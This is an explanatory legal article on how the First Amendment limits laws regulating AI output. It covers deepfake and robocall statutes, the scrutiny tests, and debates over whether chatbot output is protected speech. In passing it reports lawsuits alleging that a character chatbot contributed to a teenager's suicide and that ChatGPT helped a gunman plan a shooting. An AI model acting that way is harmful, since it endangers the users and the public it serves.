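# First Amendment limits on regulating AI output: rules on modality and rules on content

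## What the rules regulate and the tests courts apply

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It binds Congress and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, the states, so it limits how either can regulate the text, voices and pictures that artificial intelligence produces. It does not stop private companies from restricting their own products, and it does not void every law that affects speech. Courts first identify what triggers a law, which largely determines how strictly they review it.

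The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, codified in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, makes it unlawful to call a mobile or home telephone with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the prior consent of the person called, except in emergencies and a few other cases. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, confirmed in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial. The rule applies because of the voice and the use of a telephone. The subject of the call has only a minor effect; for example, telemarketers need written consent.

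California took another route with *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024), or AB 2839. For 120 days before an election, it prohibits anyone from knowingly and maliciously distributing election messages that contain certain deceptive audio or video. One clause covers a realistic fake of a candidate doing or saying something the candidate never did or said, if it is "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. Other clauses cover fakes of election officials, elected officials and voting machines. To decide whether a video breaks this rule, someone has to watch it, identify whom it shows and predict how voters will interpret it.

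### What a rule can turn on

The telephone rule is a modality rule, meaning it applies because of how someone makes, formats or delivers speech, regardless of what the speech says. Modality rules come in four kinds.

- A channel rule applies by route of delivery. The consent rule for phone calls is one, since the same AI voice on a podcast needs nobody's consent.
- A production rule applies by method of making. California's AB 2355, which Skadden's *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024) describes, requires a disclaimer on advertisements that political committees generate with AI.
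- A format rule applies by medium. AB 2839 has a format limit inside it: a fabricated recording of a candidate falls within the ban, while the same invented words in a written post fall outside.
- An interaction rule applies by the manner of dealing with the user. Under a California law in force since 2019, a person who uses an online bot to sell something or sway a vote may not mislead people about its being a bot.

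Few statutes fit a single category. The telephone rule requires an artificial voice as well as a phone line, so it is partly a production rule. AB 2355 depends on the use of AI, but also on who is advertising and whether the advertisement is political. A modality trigger does not remove a content trigger in the same statute, so a legislature that sets out to regulate technology may have to defend its rule as a regulation of political speech.

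A content-based rule regulates speech because of its topic or message. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a statute that forbids AI to discuss foreign policy from any viewpoint. A viewpoint-based rule is a content-based rule that favours one side of a question. Sunstein's example is a ban on AI making negative statements about the president but not positive ones.

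The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that AB 2839 was content-based because it singled out speech about candidates, officials and ballots. The court also found the law viewpoint-based, because it banned deceptive videos that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. Finally, it found the law speaker-based, meaning that it imposed different duties on different people. Candidates could publish fakes of themselves if they labeled them, and broadcasters had exemptions that ordinary users lacked.

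The Supreme Court applied the same distinction outside AI in March 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado had banned "conversion therapy", treatment meant to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, the counsellor who sued, offered only talk therapy, according to the Free Speech Center's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). The justices ruled 8–1 that the ban, as applied to her, discriminated by viewpoint. SCOTUSblog reported that they sent the case back for a lower court to apply the strictest test and strongly hinted that the ban would fail it.

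A rule is content-neutral if it applies, and the government can justify it, without regard to the message. Whether a rule regulates modality is clear from its trigger in the statute, but whether it is content-neutral is a legal conclusion that also depends on the government's reasons. Sunstein's examples of content-neutral rules include a public university barring large language models from examinations and a legislature requiring such models to comply with general privacy law.

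### The tests

Courts use four main tests for laws that restrict or compel protected speech. The U.S. Supreme Court restated two of them in June 2025 in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, a case about a Texas law requiring certain websites with sexual material to check that visitors are adults.

Strict scrutiny governs most content-based laws. The government must show that:

1. its interest is compelling;
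2. the law fits that interest closely, which lawyers call narrow tailoring;
3. no means less restrictive of speech would achieve it.

Laws usually fail on the last two conditions, which courts often treat as one. In the AB 2839 case, the court readily accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. It struck the law down because the state had not shown that a narrower statute, existing law or fact-checking would fail to protect that interest. A state cannot meet this burden by showing only that the approach it chose was easier.

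Intermediate scrutiny governs content-neutral laws. In the wording that the Court used in *Paxton*, the law must:

1. advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech;
2. not burden substantially more speech than necessary to further that interest.

Lower courts also rely on two older formulas, and a brief on an AI law may cite any of the three. *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) concerned a man who burned his draft card in protest. Its formula suits laws that regulate conduct and catch expression along the way. Under it the government must show that:

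1. the law lies within its constitutional power;
2. the law furthers an important or substantial interest;
3. that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
4. the incidental restriction on speech is no greater than the interest requires.

*Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) arose from New York City's control of the sound at concerts in Central Park, and its formula suits limits on the time, place or manner of speech. The government must show that:

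1. it can justify the limit without reference to the content of the speech;
2. the limit is narrowly tailored to a significant interest;
3. speakers keep ample alternative channels for the same information.

Narrow tailoring is less demanding here than under strict scrutiny, because the government need not choose the least restrictive means. The requirement that a rule leave open alternative channels could matter a good deal for AI. A speaker who may not use a cloned voice on the telephone can still send a letter or make the call in person, but a ban on a whole method of making speech leaves fewer substitutes. Content-neutral rules can also be struck down. Sunstein expects that a court would reject, for example, a law that let people use AI only between 9:00 and 9:15 p.m.

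For commercial speech, chiefly advertising, courts use the test from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which New York had banned an electric utility's promotional advertising. The speech must concern lawful activity and not mislead; otherwise the government may simply prohibit it. If the speech qualifies, the government must show that:

1. its interest is substantial;
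2. the restriction directly advances that interest;
3. the restriction is no more extensive than necessary, which since 1989 has meant a reasonable fit and not the least restrictive means.

The most lenient of the four comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to add that a losing client might still owe court costs. The Court upheld that duty, and a compelled commercial disclosure now passes if:

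1. the required information is purely factual and uncontroversial;
2. the duty is reasonably related to the government's interest, in the original case preventing deception of customers;
3. the duty is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

Judges disagree about which disclosures qualify for *Zauderer* review, and a disclosure that qualifies can still fail. The Ninth Circuit rejected a warning that San Francisco required on advertisements for sugary drinks because it would have filled a fifth of each advertisement. The court held that an unduly burdensome warning fails even if it is accurate.

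Under all four tests, once a challenger shows that a law reaches protected speech, the government must justify the law with evidence. How often it succeeds depends on the test. The Supreme Court wrote in *Paxton* that strict scrutiny works only if it is "almost always fatal in fact". Some laws do survive it, such as Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, which the Court upheld in 1992. Sunstein calls the prohibition on viewpoint discrimination close to irrebuttable, and finds that other content-based restrictions are usually struck down and content-neutral ones are often upheld. Results under *Central Hudson* are harder to predict, though since the mid-1990s the Supreme Court has struck down most of the advertising restrictions it has reviewed under it.

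The Texas case shows how much the choice of test matters. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, reasoning that the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The appeals court applied rational-basis review, the minimum standard for any legislation, and let the law stand. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, because the law mainly regulated what children may see and burdened adults only incidentally, and upheld it. The challengers had won under strict scrutiny by arguing that other methods would protect children better, but that argument had little effect under intermediate scrutiny. The majority also rejected strict scrutiny because it would have put every age check in doubt, including the long-accepted ones in shops. Courts can therefore consider a test's consequences when choosing it, and a lawyer predicting the fate of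 a new AI law should allow for that.

### Speech outside the First Amendment's protection

Some kinds of speech have historically fallen outside the First Amendment, and a government that prohibits them generally needs only a rational basis. Any conceivable set of facts that would make the law reasonable will do. The main categories are these:

- Incitement: urging people to imminent lawless action when such action is likely to follow.
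- True threats: serious expressions of intent to commit violence, from a speaker who at least recklessly disregards how others will take them.
- Defamation: a false statement of fact that damages a person's reputation. Public officials and public figures must also prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
- Fraud: a knowing falsehood that a victim relies on and loses by.
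- Obscenity: sexual material that appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive by community standards and lacks serious value.
- Speech integral to crime: words that form part of an offence, such as soliciting a murder or offering a bribe.

The list is not complete; child pornography, for example, is also unprotected. But falsehood alone does not make speech unprotected. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about having won military medals. A legislature that wants to punish a deepfake (synthetic or altered media that realistically shows something that never happened) therefore has to point to more than the fact that it is fake.

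Comparing a statute to defamation or fraud law does not help a state defend it if the statute omits the elements of those claims. California made this comparison for AB 2839. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California answered that defamation requires harm, while AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm, and that fraud requires reliance and injury, which AB 2839 did not mention. AB 2839 also let almost anyone who saw a prohibited video sue, whereas only the person defamed can sue for defamation. The court suggested narrower versions that might fare better, including a ban on demonstrable lies about the time, place or manner of voting.

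### Facial challenges, as-applied challenges and early rulings

A facial challenge contests a law as a whole, while an as-applied challenge contests its use against one party and leaves the law enforceable against others. *Chiles* was an as-applied challenge, so the ruling does not by itself settle what Colorado may do about treatments that involve more than talk.

Facial challenges, which seek to strike down a whole law, are hard to win. Since *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media, a court must first determine everything the law covers, then decide which applications violate the First Amendment and weigh them against the rest. It can strike down the whole law only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. A broad AI statute with many harmless applications may therefore survive even if some others are unconstitutional.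 Laws that discriminate by viewpoint are more vulnerable. In the AB 2839 case, the state asked the court to apply the *Moody* test, and the court replied that a law whose text discriminates by viewpoint does so in every application.

Even when a court finds a law unconstitutional on its face, its order may not block enforcement against everyone. The August 2025 order in that case forbids California to enforce AB 2839 "against the named Plaintiffs", two individuals and the satirical site The Babylon Bee. Other speakers can cite the court's reasoning, but the order does not protect them. Two months earlier, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court had held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue orders protecting people who are not parties to a case.

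Most of the rulings on AI speech laws that reach the news are preliminary injunctions, which block a law while the case proceeds. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California explained in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) that a challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that granting one serves the public interest. In speech cases, the likelihood of winning tends to decide the other three requirements.

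A ruling that a challenger is "likely" to win is a forecast, often made within weeks and on little evidence, and it can change. Christopher Kohls had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement using a synthetic version of her voice. He sued on the day the governor signed AB 2839 and won a preliminary injunction fifteen days later. The court left open whether a spoken-disclosure rule for audio might survive on its own, and it did not decide his argument that the law was too vague. Almost eleven months later, after both sides had filed evidence, it held that the disclosure rule also failed and that the law was unconstitutionally vague.

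A preliminary injunction rests on a prediction of who will win, and that prediction can be wrong. A trial court blocked the Texas age-check law with a preliminary injunction in 2023, the appeals court vacated the injunction in 2024, and the Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court on the outcome in *Paxton*. A refusal to issue an injunction is equally provisional, since it means only that the challenger has not yet shown enough. A higher court's statement of the law lasts, even when the court is reviewing an early ruling, so *Paxton*'s choice of intermediate scrutiny binds every lower court that considers a similar age check.

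### The order of questions

A judge ruling on an AI law will usually go through five questions, and a wrong answer to an early one tends to lead to wrong answers later.

1. Is the thing regulated speech, and is it protected? If it falls in an unprotected category, the government's task is easy.
2. What triggers the rule? The judge looks for a topic, a viewpoint or a favoured speaker, including in the exemptions.
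3. Does the rule forbid speech or compel it? A duty to add a label is a burden on speech too, and outside commerce it can draw strict scrutiny.
4. Which test applies? The answers so far mostly settle this, though the parties often spend more effort here than anywhere else.
5. Does the rule pass, on the evidence that the government has put before the court?

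## Is AI output protected speech?

No person wrote the words in a chatbot's answer, and the First Amendment protects the rights of people. Whether the answer counts as someone's protected speech largely decides whether a rule about its topic faces rational-basis review or strict scrutiny. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that the software has no constitutional rights. They disagree about whether the output is protected through the rights of its readers, the company that built the model or the person who typed the prompt.

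### The case for protection

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that the First Amendment protects AI output mainly because of readers' rights. The Supreme Court has long held that the First Amendment covers receiving information as well as sending it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The sender was a foreign government, so the Court relied on the rights of the American addressee. Volokh and colleagues add that readers have a protected interest in Aristotle's work, even though courts often say the dead have no constitutional rights. If a reader's right does not depend on who produced a text, it should extend to text that a model produced. For example, they say, a state law against AI output that criticises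 the government would keep readers from arguments they might find persuasive.

A state could reply that readers have a right only to what companies may lawfully publish. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) answers with *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. The Court struck down the ordinance because cautious booksellers would stock less, leaving the public with less to read. If fear of liability led an AI company to withhold answers, its users would likewise have less to read.

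Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that the search for a human speaker is unnecessary. Courts protect anonymous and corporate speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court protected violent video games, where events on the screen depend partly on the player. *Brown* gives the argument only limited support, however, because designers wrote the games' characters, dialogue and plots.

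The developer's claim comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large platforms moderate posts. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but explained that a company engages in its own expression when it compiles and edits other people's speech. It relied on older cases, including *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), which held that Florida could not make a newspaper print a candidate's reply to criticism. Barthold argues that AI companies make comparable editorial choices when they select training data, set training objectives and build guardrails.

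Volokh and colleagues are less sure of this claim. They compare fine-tuning a model to hiring reporters, and note that some developers write a "constitution" telling a model how to respond. But they concede that the argument may be too broad, because hiring and budget decisions also influence what a company says, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect every such decision. Models also produce text that nobody at the company intended. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a separate opinion in *Moody*. She asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it determine what is hateful. Her suggestion does not bind the other justices, but lower courts have used it.

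The user's claim to First Amendment protection treats AI as a tool. Several federal appeals courts protect people who film the police in public, because a recording lets them tell others what happened. Volokh and colleagues argue that using a program to draft or edit text deserves the same protection as using a camera. This argument is strong for people who go on to publish something and weaker for those who only read the answer.

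### The case against

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that a model's output is not protected because no one with First Amendment rights is communicating it. A model learns the rules that generate its output in training. Developers do not write these rules, which are too complex for anyone to predict the response to a new prompt. The model can produce almost any opinion, including many that its developers would reject. Users are not speaking either, because they prompt a model to get something they have not already thought of. Salib compares the developer to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's own, and the user to a person in a conversation, who does not speak the other person's words. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so the company has no claim if none of them is speaking.

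Salib wants to make room for safety laws, which he fears would struggle under strict scrutiny, though some might pass. The First Amendment gives weaker protection to activities and equipment that help people speak, such as listening and loudspeakers. Salib puts AI output in this group, where courts apply intermediate scrutiny or something more lenient. He expects lawmakers to have "significant, but not limitless, discretion".

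In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue that a language model has no intention to communicate when it repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word. They conclude that its output is not speech and that users therefore have at most a weak right to receive it. They limit this claim to general-purpose models and accept that output may be speech when a developer directs a model to produce something in particular.

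These writers differ most over how strong a reader's right is when the speaker has none. *Lamont* favours protection, because the Court struck down a law that only burdened readers by making them return a card. *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) is better for Salib. The Court recognised that American academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, but let the government keep him out of the country. Barthold calls the case "a wash". Courts defer heavily to the government on immigration, so *Mandel* is probably a poor guide to a domestic law on chatbots.

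The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig relies on *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), in which a federal court upheld a ban on campaign spending by certain foreigners, even though some Americans might have wanted to hear from them. Volokh and colleagues reply that *Bluman* rests on special rules about foreigners' participation in elections and other governmental processes. If they are right, the case could at most help a state defend limits on AI in campaigns.

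### Asking what a person contributed

Sunstein avoids the question of the machine's legal status by asking whom a law regulates. If the government forbids someone to create or use AI-generated material, he argues, it is regulating a person, and "It is not relevant that AI generated the text." This approach protects whatever a person prompts or uses without giving the software any rights.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published a proposal in 2026 for a threshold test that would sort outputs more finely. It adapts the approach of the US Copyright Office, which had to decide when a person is the author of something made with AI. The test has two parts:

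1. How much did a human contribute to the expression?
2. How far could that human have predicted the output?

The copyright approach goes back to 1884, when the Supreme Court held that the photographer of an Oscar Wilde portrait was its author because he had arranged the pose and the costume. Someone who merely describes to an AI system what a work should look like has not done as much. Under the Knight proposal, a journalist who uses AI to tighten an article passes the test. An artist who chooses among hundreds of generated images has protection for the selection and arrangement, but not for the images themselves. A campaign worker who launches a swarm of agents with a general instruction fails, as, presumably, does a site that publishes hundreds of AI articles a day with nominal review.

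A test of the speaker's contribution does not settle whether readers have a right to receive AI output. The Knight proposal responds that cases such as *Lamont* involved human speakers, and it cites a court that refused to recognise a right to hear captive macaques. It also cites *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Supreme Court found that people asserting a general right to hear others on social media lacked standing to sue. Standing seems easier to establish for a user who could not get a particular chatbot to answer a particular question because of a state law.

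### Three outputs

An essay that someone drafts with a chatbot, edits and publishes passes the Knight test, and on Salib's theory the chatbot was a tool for the writer's own speech. The California deepfake case also supports protection, since the court applied strict scrutiny to a ban covering Christopher Kohls's parody even though he had used a synthetic voice. The theories may give different results if the state regulates the drafting software but not the published essay. Salib would then apply a weaker test, while Volokh and colleagues would treat the law much like a restriction on cameras or printing presses.

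An answer to a factual question is the hardest of the three. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit. Neither she nor anyone at the company wrote the answer, so the case for protection depends mainly on her right to receive it. Lyons would protect it fully, noting that the Supreme Court protected drug-price advertising in 1976 because the public had an interest in that information. Salib would give her interest some weight, and Atkinson and colleagues little or none. The answer probably fails the Knight test unless the company can show that it predictably carries out the company's own choices.

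The company would have a better claim that a response is its own speech if it deliberately trained the model to give that response, such as a crisis-line number or a refusal to help with a weapon. Even Atkinson and colleagues allow for this possibility when a developer directs the output. A law that dictates what a chatbot must refuse could therefore intrude on the company's editorial judgment more than a law that restricts the chatbot's ordinary answers, although both burden readers.

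An autonomous agent's post has the weakest claim to First Amendment protection. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, imagines a campaign volunteer who tells an agent to promote a candidate. Weeks later, the agent writes and publishes a post on its own. No person wrote, selected or approved that post, so it would fail the Knight test. Voters may still want to read it, and Barthold considers its origin irrelevant.

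Even if a court did not regard AI output as speech, a state would take a legal risk by banning only the agents that support one party. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a government may not single out disfavoured views even within an unprotected category such as fighting words, meaning insults likely to provoke violence. That case concerned human expression, so a court would have to decide whether the rule also covers output that is not speech.

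### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that play characters. He became attached to one based on *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its two founders and Google. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

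The defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit. At that stage, the judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users had a right to receive the characters' speech. Garcia replied that the company could not invoke its users' rights and that the output was not speech in any case. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, supported her with a brief arguing that chatbots generate text by statistical methods and without human intent.

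In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted the first part of the defence argument in May 2025. She held that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer vendor had once been allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it barred the vendor from serving. But the company still had to show that the output was protected speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage".

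The defendants compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, but in Conway's view they did not develop the comparison. She wrote that the decision depended on how Character.AI resembled protected media, and that some resemblance was not enough. In *Brown*, for instance, the Supreme Court explained that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Conway also noted that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights, citing a 1983 decision that said the same of a talking cat.

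Conway declined to hold, on the arguments before her, that the output was speech, and left the defendants free to try again. Courthouse News overstated the order by reporting her as saying that large language models "are not speech". She let the product claims continue so far as they arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than from its ideas or expressions. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, called that distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

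Goldman, a law professor, also criticised the defendants for giving up some of their strongest arguments by relying on their users' right to listen instead of claiming their own right to publish. As a result, *Garcia* barely tested the editorial claim that Barthold draws from *Moody*.

A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Free-speech and digital-rights groups filed two briefs supporting an early appeal, FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) and CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The parties settled in January 2026, so the case gave no definitive answer on whether AI output is protected speech. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

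Later cases have not settled the question either. In July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements generated by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Defamation is unprotected no matter who the speaker is, so a court can hear such a case without deciding whether AI output is speech.

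The question arises more directly in a suit against OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff's husband died in the attack, which she says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect the company. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what the gunman intended. No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's output is speech.

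### The ruling on personalised feeds

The closest ruling from 2026 concerns social media. California's SB 976 bars platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's verifiable consent. The law defines such a feed as one that selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the viewer, with exceptions for searches and for material the viewer has requested. *Moody* did not decide whether the First Amendment protects these feeds; the majority said in a footnote that it was not dealing with algorithms that respond solely to how users act online.

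In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a trade association's challenge to these provisions. Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, described a spectrum running from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' preferences back to them. Where a feed falls depends on how the company designed it, so each company had to bring its own case, as Meta, TikTok and Google did.

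The trial judge ruled against the companies in August 2026. The companies said their feeds conveyed a message, which was roughly that the user would find these posts interesting. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) found that the companies did not themselves decide what was interesting. Their software estimates, for example, how likely a user is to like, comment on or finish a video, and combines the estimates into a score. Davila called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

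Davila compared the companies' message to a sentence with a blank in it. A company may decide to show users whatever they are likely to enjoy, but editorial judgment lies in choosing what fills the blank. Showing someone a series of cat videos does not mean that anyone at the company has an opinion about cats, but when a platform removes hate speech under rules its staff wrote, people have made the choice. He therefore treated content moderation as expressive and personalisation as not, although both shape the same feed.

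The companies also relied on their users' right to receive information. Davila rejected that argument because SB 976 does not remove any posts, and minors can still search for them. His ruling is preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could show the provisions to be unconstitutional. The companies have appealed, and Davila refused to block the law during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes the ruling, pointing out that the *Moody* footnote postponed the question of recommendation feeds.

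Parts of this reasoning could apply to chatbots. A developer who trains a model to be helpful sets a general goal, and the model supplies the words of each answer, so Davila's image of the blank fits quite well. It supports Salib's view that developers do not communicate particular outputs, and the distinction between an open-ended answer and a refusal that follows the company's written policy. A chatbot that adapts its replies to a user's history is even more like the feeds in the case.

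The ruling carries over less well to chatbots in two respects. First, a feed arranges posts that other people wrote. Nobody in the case doubted that the posts were speech, and the dispute was whether arranging them conveyed any further message. A chatbot composes text that a reader can learn from, disagree with or be misled by, and the mirror comparison does not explain why such text would lack meaning. Second, Davila's answer to the listeners' claim depended on minors being able to find the same posts by searching. If a law forbids a chatbot to answer a question, the user may find the underlying facts elsewhere but cannot get that answer.

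A company could also lose both Section 230 immunity and First Amendment protection for its model's output. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from liability for what others post, but it may not cover text that a company's own model generates. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reasons that material a platform generates itself should at least count as the platform's protected expression. The firm warns that Davila's ruling calls into question whether platforms would have that protection in place of Section 230 immunity.

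### Would people have to prove that their words are human?

If the law protected human expression but not machine output, someone would have to tell them apart. Branum, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that this burden would fall mainly on ordinary users. Platforms that were liable for machine-made posts, or legally required to block them, would need a way to identify human authors.

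The available tools do not do this reliably. OpenAI withdrew its AI-text detector in 2023 because of low accuracy, and researchers have found that detectors disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers. Records attached to a file can show that someone used an AI program on it, but not whether a person endorses the result. Identity checks show that a real person controls an account, though that person may be posting text written entirely by a model. Branum expects institutions to rely on identity checks anyway, because their results are at least clear.

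Such checks would make it harder to speak anonymously, which the Supreme Court has protected since it struck down a Los Angeles ban on anonymous handbills in *Talley v. California* (1960). They also create records that can leak. The messaging service Discord disclosed in 2025 that a breach may have exposed about 70,000 images of government IDs that users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age.

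Branum fears that courts would review these measures as leniently as they reviewed the Texas age check. A state that let only verified humans post on large platforms could argue that its rule targets unprotected machine output and burdens speech only incidentally, even though every human user would have to verify that they are human before posting.

The Knight proposal tries to meet this concern with presumptions. The law would presume a human speaker by default. In a borderline case, a person who submitted prompts, drafts or chat logs showing a meaningful contribution would have a safe harbour, and the other side would have to prove that the human role was too remote. The law would presume no human speaker for output produced faster than any human could oversee.

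This is a reasonable answer for lawsuits, where a judge can examine the evidence. It is less convincing for a platform that must sort millions of posts without seeing anyone's drafts. Someone who wants to remain anonymous may also be unwilling to hand over chat logs.

Branum objects to the consequences of a no-speech rule, but her objection does not show that AI output is speech. She accepts that courts could handle the question of whether an unknown author is human in individual lawsuits. That question does not arise when a law regulates a known chatbot provider or requires automated replies to be labeled.

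## Telling a modality rule from a content rule

A statute can regulate "synthetic media" by name and still be a regulation of what people say. To sort a law, a judge examines three parts of it in order:

1. The trigger: whether applying the rule depends on the topic or message of the speech.
2. The exemptions: whether they favour some topics, or favour some speakers because of what those speakers are likely to say.
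3. The justification: whether the government's reason for the rule depends on the message.

If the answer at any stage is yes, the rule is content-based. Courts usually then apply strict scrutiny, though the Supreme Court did not apply it to the Texas age-check law. The test starts with the text because a good reason cannot make a statute content-neutral if its text draws distinctions based on message.

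### The trigger

The leading case concerned church signs. Good News Community Church in Gilbert, Arizona, owned no building, so it held services in schools and other borrowed spaces. Every Saturday its members put out 15 to 20 signs giving the time and place of the next service. The town's sign code set different limits for different kinds of sign. An "ideological" sign could measure 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. A "political" sign could measure up to 32 square feet during election season. A sign directing people to a nonprofit group's event could measure only six square feet and had to come down within an hour of the event's end. The town cited the church twice.

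In the Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), all nine justices ruled for the church, and six joined an opinion that set the modern rule. The appeals court had upheld the town's sign code because the town did not object to the church's message. The majority held that courts must first check whether the text of a law draws distinctions based on the message. If it does, strict scrutiny applies "regardless of the government's benign motive", because a later official could use the same text against speech he dislikes. The code failed strict scrutiny because the town said it wanted attractive streets and safe traffic, yet it allowed any number of larger ideological signs, which are no more attractive and probably more distracting to drivers.

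Part of Reed v. Town of Gilbert bears directly on AI election laws. The town defined a political sign as one "designed to influence the outcome of an election". The Supreme Court called deciding whether a sign met that definition an "obvious content-based inquiry", and said that tying a rule to an event such as an election does not make it neutral. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two others in the majority, listed rules that would be neutral. They include limits on size and location, and rules that distinguish lighted signs from unlighted ones or electronic signs with changing messages from fixed signs. Most of these are format rules, which an inspector could enforce without reading the sign.

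Some courts then took *Reed* to mean that a rule is content-based whenever an official has to read the speech to apply it. Austin, Texas, let businesses digitise signs on their own premises but not "off-premises" signs, which advertise something located elsewhere. Reagan, a billboard company, sued when the city refused to let it digitise its billboards. The appeals court ruled for the company, because nobody can tell whether a sign is off-premises without reading it.

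In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC* (2022), five Supreme Court justices rejected as "too extreme" the view that a rule is based on content whenever an official must read a sign to apply it. An inspector reads the billboard only to learn whether the thing it advertises is on the same site, so the city's rule drew a line by location. The majority compared it to rules on soliciting money. An officer has to hear what someone says to know whether they are asking for a donation, but the Court has long treated such rules as neutral if they do not discriminate by topic or viewpoint.

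Justice Clarence Thomas (2022), dissenting in *City of Austin*, imagined three signs outside a Catholic bookstore. "Buy More Books" is probably on-premises and "Visit the Holy Land" probably off-premises, while "Go to Confession" depends on whether a priest hears confessions there. An official sorting those signs is plainly considering what they say. Thomas also listed broad categories the Court had treated as content-based, including editorialising, anonymous speech and the promotion of prescription drugs. He saw no principled way to decide which categories are specific enough to count as a "topic".

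After *City of Austin*, a state can concede that someone must watch a video to apply its deepfake law and still argue that the law is content-neutral. The result depends on what the viewer has to look for. An official checking whether the video shows a governor taking a bribe is looking for a message, while a technician checking the file for a tag embedded by AI software is not. Words such as "realistic" and "deceptive" are harder to classify because they name no topic but depend on what a viewer would believe. On Thomas's reading, such a word is enough to make a law content-based, but on the majority's reading, the state can still argue that the law is neutral.

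### The exemptions

A rule with a content-neutral trigger can become content-based when legislatures add exemptions for speech they value. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), an exemption for calls collecting government-backed debts introduced a content distinction into the federal robocall ban.

Exemptions for particular speakers need closer reading, because a law can favour a message by favouring a speaker. The Supreme Court wrote that a law limiting the content of only newspapers could not avoid strict scrutiny merely because it was called speaker-based.

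In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the Court accepted as content-neutral a law that required cable companies to reserve some of their channels for local broadcast stations. The law favoured broadcasters over cable networks, but five justices found that it did so because broadcasters transmit programmes over the air, and that it applied whatever the programmes were. The other four pointed out that Congress had praised broadcasters' local news and educational programming, which suggested that it wanted viewers to see that content.

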